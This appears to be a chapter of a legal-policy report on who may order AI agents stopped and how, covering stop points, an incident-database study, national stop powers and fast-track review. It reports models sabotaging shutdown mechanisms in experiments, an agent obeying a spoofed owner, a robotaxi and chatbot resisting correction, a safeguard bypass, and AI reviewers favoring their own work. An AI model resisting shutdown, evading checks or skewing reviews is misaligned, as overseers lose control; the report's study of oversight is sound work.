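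## Deciding who may order a stop, and whether the order can take effect

An automatic hold responds only to conditions its designers thought to measure. Other faults continue until somebody uses stop authority, the legal power to order a halt to a running system or activity. But an agent usually depends on several companies, and the company that receives the order may be able to halt only part of the agent.

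In *The Law of Stop*, Perez asks four questions about any power to order a halt. What can people halt, and would halting it do harm? Who may order the halt? What evidence justifies it? Whose knowledge counts when people disagree about that evidence?

These questions matter even for the red button on an escalator. In February 2026, a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Anyone could have pressed the button, but riders walked past for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee stopped it. The man died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

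Other machines need tighter rules. Cutting the power to a chemical plant can cause an explosion, so trained operators shut it down in a set sequence. In California's refineries, any employee may recommend a shutdown, and the operator in charge of the unit may order one. On a modern train, a passenger who pulls the alarm between stations alerts the driver, who decides whether to stop there or continue to a platform.

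The organization that notices a problem with an AI agent may not be one that can stop it. If the hospital group's purchasing agents go wrong, an unpaid supplier may notice first. The group can cancel the agents' passwords, but only the AI developer can shut off the model they run on.

### Six places to halt an agent

An AI model only produces output, such as a request to pay an invoice. A separate program reads the request and carries it out, using passwords and digital keys. The program and the model usually run on different companies' servers. Perez identifies six places where somebody could stop the combined system.

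| Place | Who usually controls it | What a halt there leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | AI developer | Instructions the model has already issued |
| Connections to tools and services | Organization using the agent | The program, which may retry or find another route |
| The program's server | That organization or its cloud company | The model, and any copy of the program started elsewhere |
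| The model's servers | AI developer | The program, with its requests already sent |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Chips already in use, because export controls cover buying them and not running them |
| The power supply | Utility or data center | Everything the agent has already done elsewhere, and possibly damaged logs |

Stopping an agent at any of these places does not recall messages it has sent or reverse payments it has made. Perez adds that the Hugging Face attack revealed another place to intervene, the shared message board that OpenAI's agents used to coordinate.

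The sequence of the halts matters too. If the hospital group first asks the developer to shut off the model, payments already in the queue still go out. If it first asks the bank to reject the agents' credentials, payments stop at once, though the agents can still place orders that the group can't pay for. The group should probably start with the bank, then stop the program, and ask the developer to shut off the model last. Perez found no law that sets such a sequence or provides for halting an agent in several places at once.

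Controls outside the model are also safer because the model may not cooperate. Perez cites an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues that ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs so they could finish a task. Putting the instruction to allow shutdown in the system prompt, the standing instructions that outrank a user's messages, made most models more likely to resist. These tests were artificial, and in a benchmark of ordinary, harmless scenarios, the rate of misbehavior that involved resisting shutdown was about 16%.

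Agents can also obey too readily. Perez describes one that deleted its files, handed over administrative control and shut itself down because a stranger changed a display name to match the owner's. So something other than the agent has to check who sent a stop command and whether that person had the right to send it.

### How often people stop harmful AI systems

Perez studied this with the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms and near-harms. The May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents dating back to 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop the method, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400 independently. For each incident, the models read a summary and up to eight reports. Perez excluded 187 of the 1,400 because AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

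Nothing interrupted the system or the harm in 972 of these, or 80%. Perez did not count a withdrawal as a stop if the harm was already complete. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a California mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol, and the mall took its robots off patrol only days later.

Companies decided on 76 of the 241 stops themselves, including Microsoft's withdrawal of its chatbot Tay within a day of it posting racist messages. Government agencies and other executive authorities ordered 58, and courts ordered 41. Platforms or cloud companies cut off access in 34 cases. A technical cutoff inside the system, the mechanism closest to a kill switch, accounted for only 32.

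The models also judged whether a stop would have been possible in the incidents that had none. They never found one impossible in principle. In 340 incidents a stop was available but nobody used it, in 506 the legal authority was missing, and in 126 the technology was missing. Perez's example of a legal gap is COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. American courts could easily have done without it, but no institution had the job of suspending it when evidence of errors and racial bias emerged. The mall robot is an example of a technical gap, because it could not recognize the danger in time.

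The balance between law and technology reverses for autonomous systems. The table divides all 1,213 incidents by the system's level of autonomy, using counts derived from Perez's figures. Assistive systems help a person decide, while agentic systems act over several steps with little supervision.

| | Non-agentic | Assistive | Agentic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 155 | 48 | 38 |
| Stop available but not used | 190 | 103 | 47 |
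| Legal authority missing | 467 | 34 | 5 |
| Technology missing | 71 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 883 | 210 | 120 |

Among incidents where something was missing, the missing element was legal authority in 87% of the non-agentic incidents but only 14% of the agentic ones. This share varied about as widely by type of harm, at 92% for economic harms, 90% for societal harms and 83% for informational harms, such as deepfakes, but only 20% for physical harms.

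A law that only gave an official the power to stop agents would therefore have done nothing in those 30 agentic incidents, because nobody could have carried out the order. Lawmakers would also have to require companies to build a working stop mechanism. But the table shows a more common failure, which Perez's discussion of agentic systems mostly leaves out. In 47 of the 82 agentic incidents where the agent was not stopped, a stop mechanism was available but nobody used it. Better alarms and clearer responsibility might have helped more in those cases than new equipment or a new law.

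Only six of the 30 technical gaps involved software agents, while 15 involved vehicles and eight involved robots, so the data are less informative about software agents than the word "agentic" suggests. A car that cannot detect a truck in its path needs a technical advance, but a bank already knows how to block a purchasing program. Missing technology is therefore probably a smaller problem for the hospital group than Perez's percentages imply. Perez found only two cases of a system resisting a stop: a Cruise robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer, and the chatbot Grok, which kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

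### How reliable the incident study is

The two models agreed on whether AI was central to the harm in 91% of incidents, on what stopped the system in 80%, and on whether a stop was feasible in 60%. Some of this agreement is chance, because two coders who often answer "no stop" will often match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning agreement no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.47 for AI's role, 0.46 for what stopped the system and 0.32 for feasibility, so the feasibility judgments are the least reliable.

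Perez resolved the disagreements through hand review and rules fixed in advance, and most remaining ties went against the article's argument. Resolving those ties the other way would raise the share without a stop from 80% to about 86%. The models could also agree and both be wrong. Perez rechecked 24 cases they had agreed on, chosen because they were difficult or important, and changed five.

The finding that law was usually the missing element depends heavily on one rule. Perez treated harm from deepfakes and similar content shared on platforms as a legal gap, reasoning that the main thing missing was a duty to remove the content. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 legal gaps. Perez acknowledges that nobody can reliably screen such content in advance, so a reader could call many of these gaps technical. If all 249 were technical, the legal share would fall from 80% to 41%. The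 reversal for agentic systems doesn't depend on this rule, but it rests on only 35 incidents and on judgments of autonomy, on which the models' agreement was especially low. Perez had not planned that comparison and presents it as exploratory.

Finally, the database consists of public reports, mostly of things that went wrong. If a bank halts a faulty agent before any money is lost, the incident will probably never appear there. The 80% figure therefore likely overstates how often people fail to stop AI systems in general.

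### Stop powers in five jurisdictions

Perez also examined 40 AI laws, standards and company policies, and found binding stop requirements in seven.

| Jurisdiction | Who can order or must make a stop | Condition | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Organizations using high-risk systems must suspend them; national authorities can require withdrawal or recall | Reason to think the system presents a risk | No public authority can order the use of the built-in stop button |
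| South Korea | The head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies | No agency has clear responsibility, and the recipient can refuse for "good cause" |
| Vietnam | Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system; state agencies can require suspension | A serious incident | For new systems, the power begins only after an incident |
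| China | Providers must stop illegal content or, for humanlike chat services, respond to major security threats; regulators can suspend services | Illegal content, a major threat, or refusal to correct a violation | The powers aim mainly at content and services, not at agents' actions |
| United States | No AI-specific federal power; in California, a provider must revoke certain licenses within 96 hours | A licensee disables the labeling of AI-generated content | The system keeps running for everyone else |

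The EU has the most detailed rules, but they leave the fastest stop to private companies. A national authority can give a company up to 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall a risky system. The faulty purchasing fleet would misdirect about $12 million in that time. Separately, the European Commission can require developers to restrict or withdraw general-purpose models, which can be adapted to many tasks. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

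The EU rules also give little weight to what users of a system know. A hospital, for example, must suspend a high-risk system if it has reason to think that normal use presents a risk, but it depends on the provider's instructions to judge what counts as normal use. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider before the authorities. Perez proposes that the hospital notify both at once and have access to the provider's test records, and that authorities give a reasoned decision when the hospital presents credible evidence.

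Korea's emergency power comes closest to an order to halt a running agent, but it wouldn't cover misdirected payments unless they endangered patients, for instance by cutting off a drug supplier. A newer Korean law, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister order a company to stop violating its safety duties, but only after an investigation.

American regulators have stronger powers in older fields, but those powers vary. A federal workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the factory, so the labor secretary has to ask a court to do it. The environmental regulator can issue its own emergency order, lasting up to 60 days, if going to court isn't practicable. The aviation regulator can ground an entire aircraft type, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. Congress has not decided which of these arrangements should apply to AI.

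Perez finds that the main safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind cover delaying a model's development or release, but do not commit the companies to halting one that is already running.

### The June 2026 export-control directive

The US government had no power designed for AI, so it used export law. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, but with filters that sent requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic had given Mythos to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90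 minutes to take Fable down.

The government's reason was that somebody had demonstrated a way around the safeguards. It had a plausible case for acting before holding a public hearing, since a long hearing could have left the method in use and drawn more attention to it. But officials never published the directive or disclosed a specific national-security finding that outsiders could check.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". If Anthropic was right about the other models, withdrawing its own did little to stop a determined attacker.

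Access returned in stages. Anthropic trained a new filter to block the bypass, and the government validated the fix. Anthropic restored access on June 30 and relaunched Fable worldwide on July 1, 19 days after the directive.

Anthropic had the means to stop the models. It and the government disagreed about the rest of Perez's questions: who had the authority to order a stop, what evidence was enough, and whose technical judgment should prevail. Both had an interest in the answers, because Anthropic was losing sales and the government had already committed itself to the stop.

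In Lawfare, Conner calls the wider arrangement a de facto licensing system, even though the executive order of June 2 disclaimed any mandatory license. The term fairly describes the effect, since Anthropic could not sell its best models until officials were satisfied. Under an ordinary licensing law, however, a company would know what it had to prove, when to expect a decision and where to appeal. The June directive worked like a license requirement but lacked these protections.

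The directive's terms covered foreign nationals, but American customers lost access too. If the hospital group's agents had run on Fable, the group would have had to move 6,000 payments an hour to another model or to clerks, though its agents had done nothing wrong.

### The proposed AI Kill Switch Act

U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, have proposed a dedicated power to order AI systems stopped. Their *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, and companies that offer such systems to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them. The Department of Homeland Security could revise both definitions each year.

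These companies would have to be able to stop a model's output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The homeland security secretary could order a proportionate response after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company would then have to preserve the model and its records, warn affected users where practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed. The department would verify this by audit or inspection. Disobeying an order could cost the company $20 million a day.

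The secretary could act only after a "covered incident" occurred. Such incidents include sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, a system hiding its actions from monitors, a loss of control, or unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in damage. At $24,000 an hour, the purchasing fleet would take nearly six months to do that much damage. The June directive probably wouldn't have qualified, because finding a way around a filter is not on the list.

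Incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" don't count. OpenAI could have argued that this exception covered the Hugging Face attack, which began in a test. The government could have replied that the bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, which the agents had left. Congress could settle the point by exempting only tests whose effects stay inside the test environment.

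Perez welcomes the proposal as the first in the US to give a public authority power over a running AI system, but would go further. Under Perez's plan, the responsible agency could act against serious, imminent harm before an incident was complete. It could also send orders to cloud companies and to the services that connect agents to their tools. The agency would give reasons for each order and state the conditions for restarting. Each order would expire after a short period unless the agency showed a continuing need.

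Lieu introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, and it went to the subcommittee on cybersecurity. In August, he argued that Congress should pass it in 2026 because advanced models were already hacking other companies, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). It had not become law by November 26, when Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted it passed before the current Congress ends. If it hasn't passed by early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

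Senators have discussed a broader power. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, September 2026) describes a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. The power to block models might well have covered the June case, but overriding state laws would also remove other authorities that could act if the federal government did not.

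### Letting users revoke an agent's authority

The draft *AI AGENT Act* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) would let consumers revoke their agents' authority on platforms with at least 50 million US customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would have to ensure that revoking is easy and that the platform promptly learns of it. Prompt notice is valuable because the platform can then refuse the agent's requests even if the agent's program is still running.

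Providers of agents would have to register with the FTC, which could remove providers that repeatedly commit violations, according to a summary by the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026). Platforms could also deny access in some cases, but would have to report each denial. The draft assumes that agents enter through a separate connection built for them. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the draft does not address agents that operate a user's browser and appear to the platform as the user. In that case, the platform might not know whose requests to refuse.

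Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, objects that the draft depends on technology that does not yet exist, including the user's kill switch and reliable records of why an agent acted. Goodman does not consider this fatal, because legal requirements can push companies to develop the technology if the government can enforce them. The registration of agents could also become more political, because a 2026 Supreme Court decision allows the president to fire FTC commissioners.

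The draft is at an earlier stage than the House bill. Warner released it for discussion on June 29, 2026, and had not formally introduced it when the law firm DLA Piper summarized it two days later. The summary, *Senator Warner’s discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026), notes that the federal standards agency would have to identify technical methods for revoking authority in real time. The draft is about consumers, but the hospital group could use the same methods for its own agents.

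### One central authority or several

With a single authority, a hospital or developer would have one office to call, and it would be clear who was responsible for a failure to act. In Korea, by contrast, every agency head can request a shutdown, so each may assume that another will. The US executive order of June 2 divides AI security tasks among five officials without naming a leader, and Perez notes that none of them was involved when the government acted against Anthropic ten days later.

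But a central authority would need others to carry out its orders. It would have to know which companies run each part of an agent, contact them in the right sequence and check that every part had stopped. Voluntary cooperation is a weak substitute. When companies and internet organizations worked together against the Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in 2008, one participant said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Perez would therefore require each company to maintain its own stop and agree to a shared plan before the agent starts work.

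Frimpong (2026) gives a reason to be careful about adding more bodies. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* argues that new regulation leads organizations to create committees, compliance offices and reporting procedures that make AI look better governed but weaken actual control. Responsibility spreads across departments, some new bodies have no power to intervene, and outside suppliers control the technology. In AI lending, for example, the technology, compliance, legal, data and operations teams may each own part of a decision, so a warning takes longer to reach someone who can act on it.

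This account of large organizations is plausible, but Frimpong presents it as a hypothesis and has not tested it with data. The incidents described earlier give it mixed support. Only OpenAI could shut down the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which fits the argument about outside suppliers. But OpenAI's on-call staff misread the June 27 alert, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that too many committees were to blame.

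Requiring more people to approve a stop slows it down, but adding an auditor who can only raise an alarm may shorten the response. Suppose the hospital group has three offices that each need two hours to decide. If all three must approve in turn, the decision takes six hours, but if any one can act alone, it takes two. The faster decision saves $96,000 per fault, or $192,000 in a year with two faults. Letting each office act alone also means more false alarms. If each office wrongly stops the fleet for an hour once a year, at $6,000 a time, the false alarms cost $18,000 a year, much less than the faster decisions save.

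The same rule would be reckless for a model that thousands of organizations use, because one mistaken order would cut off all of them. The number of approvals should depend on how much the order would stop. A hospital pharmacist might be allowed to halt a single agent, and the manager on duty might be allowed to halt the whole fleet. Only a national authority could order a developer to withdraw the model, and it would have to give written reasons.

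## Delegating urgent decisions to a fast reviewer

An authority with the power to stop an agent will not finish in the minutes or hours available when a purchasing fleet malfunctions if it has to gather evidence, hear both sides and write reasons. It can, however, let a faster reviewer make the first decision. Fast-track review is a quick, provisional decision that a slower institution delegates to a person, body or program, subject to later review. In its full form, the delegate acts on limited evidence, the decision expires after a set time, and the slower institution confirms or reverses it.

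### Where the law already does this

Six existing procedures use all or part of this pattern. The domain-name procedure is international, and the others are American.

| Procedure | Who decides first, and how fast | Proof required | Known reversals or errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary restraining order | A judge, sometimes within hours; lasts up to 14 days unless extended | Sworn facts that clearly show immediate and irreparable harm | No national count |
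| Emergency surveillance for foreign intelligence | The attorney general, at once; lasts up to 7 days | Reasonable grounds to think the facts would support a court order, which requires probable cause | No separate rate; in 2017 the court fully rejected 26 of 1,614 applications of all kinds |
| Suspension of a domain name that abuses a trademark | A private examiner, within about 5 days of the owner's reply | Clear and convincing evidence | Trademark holders win roughly nine cases in ten |
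| Self-certified futures contract | The exchange that offers it; trading can start the next business day | The exchange's own statement that the contract is lawful | No published rate, but the regulator seldom blocks one |
| Pre-approved change to medical AI | The manufacturer, once its tests meet the plan's criteria | The test results that the plan specifies | No published rate |
| Removal under the TAKE IT DOWN Act | The online platform, within 48 hours | A signed request stating a good-faith belief that the person shown did not consent | No published rate |

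The temporary restraining order has every part of the pattern. *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)* requires a judge who issues one without hearing the other side to record the date and hour, describe the injury and explain why that side wasn't notified. The *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* also require the court to hold the next hearing as early as possible, ahead of almost everything else, and to dissolve the order if the applicant doesn't pursue it. With two days' notice, the restrained party can ask the court to end the order. The applicant must also provide security, which is money to cover the other side's losses if the order turns out to be wrong.

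The rules for emergency surveillance add a penalty for wrong decisions. The attorney general must notify a judge at the start of the surveillance and apply for a court order within seven days. If the court refuses, the surveillance stops, and the government generally cannot use what it learned unless the information reveals a threat to somebody's life.

The court rarely refuses applications, but its approval is weak evidence that the government has its facts right. In 2020 the Justice Department's inspector general compared 25 ordinary surveillance applications with the FBI's supporting files. All 25 contained apparent errors or unsupported facts, about 20 each on average, though many were minor. Judges do not normally see those files. A body that reviews fast decisions using only the delegate's own account will miss the same kinds of errors.

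Domain-name suspension gives the absent party more opportunity to respond. The registry locks the name within 24 hours so the owner cannot transfer it, but the website stays up during the 14 days the owner has to reply. Most owners never reply, which helps explain why complainants usually win. An owner who missed the deadline can still reopen the case within six months. The equivalent for an AI agent would be to let it keep working but stop its owner from deleting or replacing it, which would preserve evidence but not limit the harm.

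With futures contracts, the delegate is the business that wants to sell them, and the regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, can object later. In 2023 the trading platform Kalshi certified contracts on which party would control Congress. The commission prohibited them after a review of about 90 days, and a federal judge overturned the prohibition a year later.

For medical AI, the Food and Drug Administration makes the slow decision in advance. It reviews a plan that lists the changes a manufacturer expects to make, the tests for each change and the results needed to pass. The manufacturer can then update its product without a new application, as long as it stays within the plan.

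The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, requires a fast decision but no later review. Platforms face penalties for leaving such an image up but are immune from liability for removing a lawful one in good faith. The Act does not require a hearing for the person who posted the image. Favoring removal may be justified because delay harms victims so much, but it will hide mistaken removals. The closest figures come from copyright, where Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) found that nearly 30% of the automated takedown requests they examined raised questions about their validity and about 4% clearly targeted the wrong material.

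These procedures also differ in what happens if the slower institution never acts. A restraining order lapses and emergency surveillance stops, but a self-certified contract keeps trading and a removed image stays down. An emergency stop on purchasing agents should probably lapse, since somebody can impose it again. If restarting an agent could cause permanent harm, the stop should continue until someone rules on it.

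The time limits for agents also need to be much shorter. Stopping the hospital group's fleet costs about $6,000 an hour, so a mistaken stop would cost about $2 million if it lasted 14 days, but $24,000 if it lasted four hours.

### Human duty officers

The simplest delegate is a person on call. In the hospital example, the bank's screen holds 185 suspicious payments in a usual hour. Suppose the group has 15 reviewers on duty. A quick check takes two minutes, or four if the reviewer must also record a reason. At four minutes per payment, each reviewer can review 15 payments an hour, and the team can review 225. If the payments arrive at random, each waits about half a minute on average before a reviewer picks it up.

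During the fault, the screen holds 284 payments an hour, and the queue grows by about 59 an hour. After four hours, 236 payments are waiting, and a new arrival will wait more than an hour. After eight hours, 472 are waiting. Even if the fault ends then, the team can review only 40 more payments an hour than arrive, so it needs almost 12 hours to catch up.

The backlog undermines the time limit on each hold. If holds expire after an hour, unexamined payments start to go out early in the fourth hour or soon after. If holds don't expire, the good payments, which make up more than 60% of the queue, wait along with the bad ones.

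Nineteen reviewers could keep up, and so could the original 15 if they spent three minutes and ten seconds on each case. The second option will tempt managers because it appears to cost nothing, but giving the reviewers fewer decisions would be better. For example, once holds pass the 240-an-hour threshold described earlier, a duty officer could decide whether to stop the whole fleet.

Reviewers may also approve cases without real scrutiny, and ordinary accuracy figures would not reveal it. On a normal day nearly all the held payments are false alarms, so a reviewer who releases everything is right 97% of the time. Each reviewer receives a faulty payment roughly once every three hours.

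Airport security has the same problem with baggage X-rays, because real weapons are rare. Some airports insert fictional images of weapons and record which screeners notice them. The hospital group could plant one bad payment per reviewer per hour. This would use one reviewer's worth of capacity and leave room for 210 real cases an hour, which is still enough on a normal day.

Even attentive experts may defer to an agent more than they realize. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, describes a randomized trial in which 50 practitioners analyzed data with an AI coding agent and recommended whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. For each of four analytical decisions, the agent made the best honest case for one of two defensible options, selected by coin flip. The practitioners chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

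When people explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's talking points and 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. The side the agent was assigned to favor on that recommendation had a smaller effect, which could have been chance. But the sides it was assigned to favor on the four earlier decisions predicted 82% of the recommendations correctly, compared with 61% if one always guessed the more common answer.

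Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), which summarizes the trial, notes that people usually assume the expert still makes the decisions that matter. The trial casts doubt on that assumption, but it measured influence rather than error, because both options were reasonable. Checking an invoice also leaves less room for judgment than choosing a statistical method. The hospital group could still easily reduce the risk by withholding the agent's explanation until reviewers have seen the invoice and the supplier's bank record and entered a provisional answer.

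### Rules that software applies before each act

Software can check every act without a queue if people write the rules beforehand. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose such a system, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), in *Law at the Speed of AI*. It would work as follows for the hospital group.

1. **Registration.** The group registers each agent with an independent registry, which gives it an identifier and ties it to a legal person, in this case the group. A cryptographic fingerprint links the record to a defined state of the software. The public record contains no names, but the registrar knows them and can disclose them where the law provides.

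2. **A machine-readable instrument.** The group writes a mandate for the agent, a legal document that combines ordinary text with clauses a program can evaluate. The code doesn't have to restate the text. In an example from Blycha and colleagues, the text requires an agent to act "as a good agent", while the code makes it call home five times a day to ask how many movie tickets to buy. If nobody answers, it buys none. Contracts with suppliers can add rules that both sides' software applies.

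3. **A verdict.** Before each act, a program outside the AI model confirms that the agent matches its registration and checks the act against the rules. It can allow the act, deny it, escalate it to a person, or forward it to the system that holds the agent's current legal record. The program also records the rule and the verdict, so evidence remains even if the agent existed for only thirty seconds.

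4. **Escalation.** If the rules don't settle a case, or they require human judgment, a named person decides. An approval covers that exact act and nothing else. If escalations flood in, the system can narrow what the agent may do or require a second approver.

5. **Revocation.** The group, or a trigger that it set in advance, cancels the agent's authority. This also cancels the credentials of any other agents that it created under that authority. Banks and suppliers refuse a canceled credential once the news reaches them, and they refuse any credential that has expired.

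A faulty agent can therefore keep dealing with a company that has not heard about the cancellation only until its credential expires. If the bank had not heard, the faulty fleet could misdirect another $576,000 with credentials that lasted a day, but at most $2,000 with credentials that lasted five minutes.

For especially risky acts, AULA can require separate approvals from several organizations' software. Blycha and colleagues compare this to a bronze tally from the ancient Chinese state of Qin. A commander had to match his half with the ruler's before mobilizing 50 or more armored troops, unless a beacon fire signaled an emergency.

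AULA relieves the duty officers only if few cases need them. With 15 reviewers, the group can escalate at most 3.75% of its 6,000 payments an hour without a queue forming. A cautious mandate that escalated every payment with any unusual feature could easily exceed that.

There is still little evidence that AULA would work. Blycha and colleagues are running simulations but have not yet reported results. They also invite governments and companies to discuss commercial implementations, so independent tests would be valuable. The closest evidence they cite is a study by Kereopa-Yorke and Praino, who placed a layer of fixed rules between users and four leading AI models that gave public-sector advice. The layer improved every model's results across about 12,600 scored responses. But it checked only single answers, and Kereopa-Yorke and Praino exclude autonomous agents from their recommendations.

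### Vague standards and unforeseen cases

Software is good at applying definite rules, such as spending limits. Researchers expressed the British Nationality Act 1981 as a logic program in 1986, and governments have since coded some tax and benefit rules, mostly in pilot projects. A law against "misleading" advertising or "unreasonable" delay is much harder to code, because its meaning depends on the circumstances.

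AULA keeps such words as legal text instead of reducing them to code, and an evaluator chosen in advance judges the act against that text. The evaluator can be a person, an AI model or a combination. This is a sensible way to preserve the law's meaning, but it sends the hard cases back to a human queue or to an AI reviewer. AULA therefore sorts decisions more than it replaces the other two kinds of delegate.

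Unforeseen cases are a more serious weakness. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that their rules do not constrain anything the drafter left out. They borrow Kolt's example of an agent that runs a profitable online business through dubious practices. A price ceiling and a list of approved customers would not stop it from misleading those customers.

The purchasing fault shows why the choice of rule matters. A $5,000 limit on each payment would allow all 120 misdirected payments an hour, since they average $200. A rule that each payment must go to the account listed in a verified supplier file would block them all, provided the file is correct.

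AULA also includes a component that learns from the responsible person's past decisions. It can deny an act, narrow the agent's authority or ask for another approval, but it cannot permit anything the written rules prohibit, even if it becomes too lenient. If it becomes too strict, it could still block a drug order, so Blycha and colleagues would also limit how far it can tighten the rules.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes building respect for the law into the agent. The agent would read statutes and court decisions in ordinary language, refuse illegal instructions and consult lawyers in hard cases. The paper contrasts this with an "AI henchman", a loyal agent that breaks the law when that would help its owner and the agent expects to get away with it. In high-stakes settings, above all government, an organization might have to show that its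 agent follows the law before deploying it.

This approach handles vague standards and new situations better, because the agent can reason about a law that nobody has coded. A purchasing agent could refuse to disguise a bribe as a delivery fee even if its mandate never mentioned bribes. But the approach would not stop the purchasing fault, because an agent that misreads an account number would judge the payment lawful and have no reason to refuse it.

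O'Keefe and colleagues would also let agents take some legal risks, since people often have to act when the law is unclear. The right amount of risk is harder to set for a fleet of agents. A 1% chance of breaking the law may be acceptable in a single difficult decision, but if each of 6,000 payments an hour carried that risk, about 60 an hour would be illegal.

Blycha and colleagues see the two approaches as complementary, because an agent that follows the law gives the outside program fewer acts to deny. The outside program still matters because an agent that interprets the law is judging its own conduct. The program also records the rule behind each verdict, and a court can examine that record later.

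Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web*, propose a broader system with five layers. The first gives each agent a permanent identity that its owner cannot transfer. The second turns rules into a form that software can check. The third settles disputes through decentralized bodies at machine speed. The fourth uses insurance, audits, labels and competition policy to influence the market for agents. The fifth carries an agent's identity, rules and past rulings across platforms and countries.

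A ruling would stay attached to the agent's permanent identity, making it harder for a company to escape the ruling by replacing the agent. Somebody would still have to recognize a near-copy as the same agent.

The dispute layer draws on Kleros, an online arbitration system that picks jurors at random from people who have put down a deposit. Jurors who vote with the majority earn money, and those who don't can lose part of their deposit. This could work for a simple question, such as whether a supplier delivered the gloves. If the standard is vague, it may reward jurors for guessing how the others will vote. Kleros's human jurors also take days, so a version that runs at machine speed would need software to make most of the decisions.

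### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer could easily clear 284 payments an hour and, unlike a fixed rule, could read the invoices. It may be very accurate when the question is clear. In Vaid's experiments on cheating, the AI reviewer rejected all but one of the cheats. But that reviewer was looking for a specific kind of misconduct, and many emergency decisions require comparing competing explanations.

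Recent tests of broader judgment are less encouraging. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard expected of employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. The best score is rising quickly. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) had reported 65% for the leading models a few weeks earlier. But the models in the November test preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious fault in a reviewer.

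A more capable AI reviewer may still favor its own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues compared 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce a model's preference for its own work, and could increase it. Using a different model as the reviewer may not remove the bias either. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites studies in which AI judges favored models from their own family, and one in which they favored models that merely functioned in similar ways. It also cautions that a simple comparison can make a judge look biased when the work it favors is actually better.

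In most of these experiments, a model grades or chooses between pieces of work, which is a different task from checking an account number. The bias would matter more if a supplier's complaint contradicted the purchasing agent's log, because one version of events would come from a person and the other from a model, perhaps the same model as the reviewer.

Shared errors could do more damage than favoritism. Suppose the agent misdirects 120 payments an hour and an AI reviewer checks all of them. If the reviewer misses 10%, independently of the agent's mistake, 12 payments go out each hour, costing $2,400. If it instead misreads half of the invoices in the same way as the agent and misses 10% of the rest, 66 payments go out each hour, costing $13,200. This reviewer would still catch 90% of the errors in a test that used randomly chosen ones.

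AULA's written rules can require its learning component to run on a different model from the agent. This helps, but the group should also test the reviewer on mistakes its agents have made. If the reviewer misreads the same invoices as the agents, it adds little protection, even when a different company built it.

Arbitration is an early example of AI use in formal decisions. In *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the American Arbitration Association announced a system for construction disputes between two parties who agree to proceed without live testimony. According to Troutman's *The AI Arbitrator*, developers trained the system on past awards, and both parties must opt in. The parties first check the AI's summary of their case. The AI then drafts an award, and a human arbitrator reviews it, changes it if necessary and signs it.

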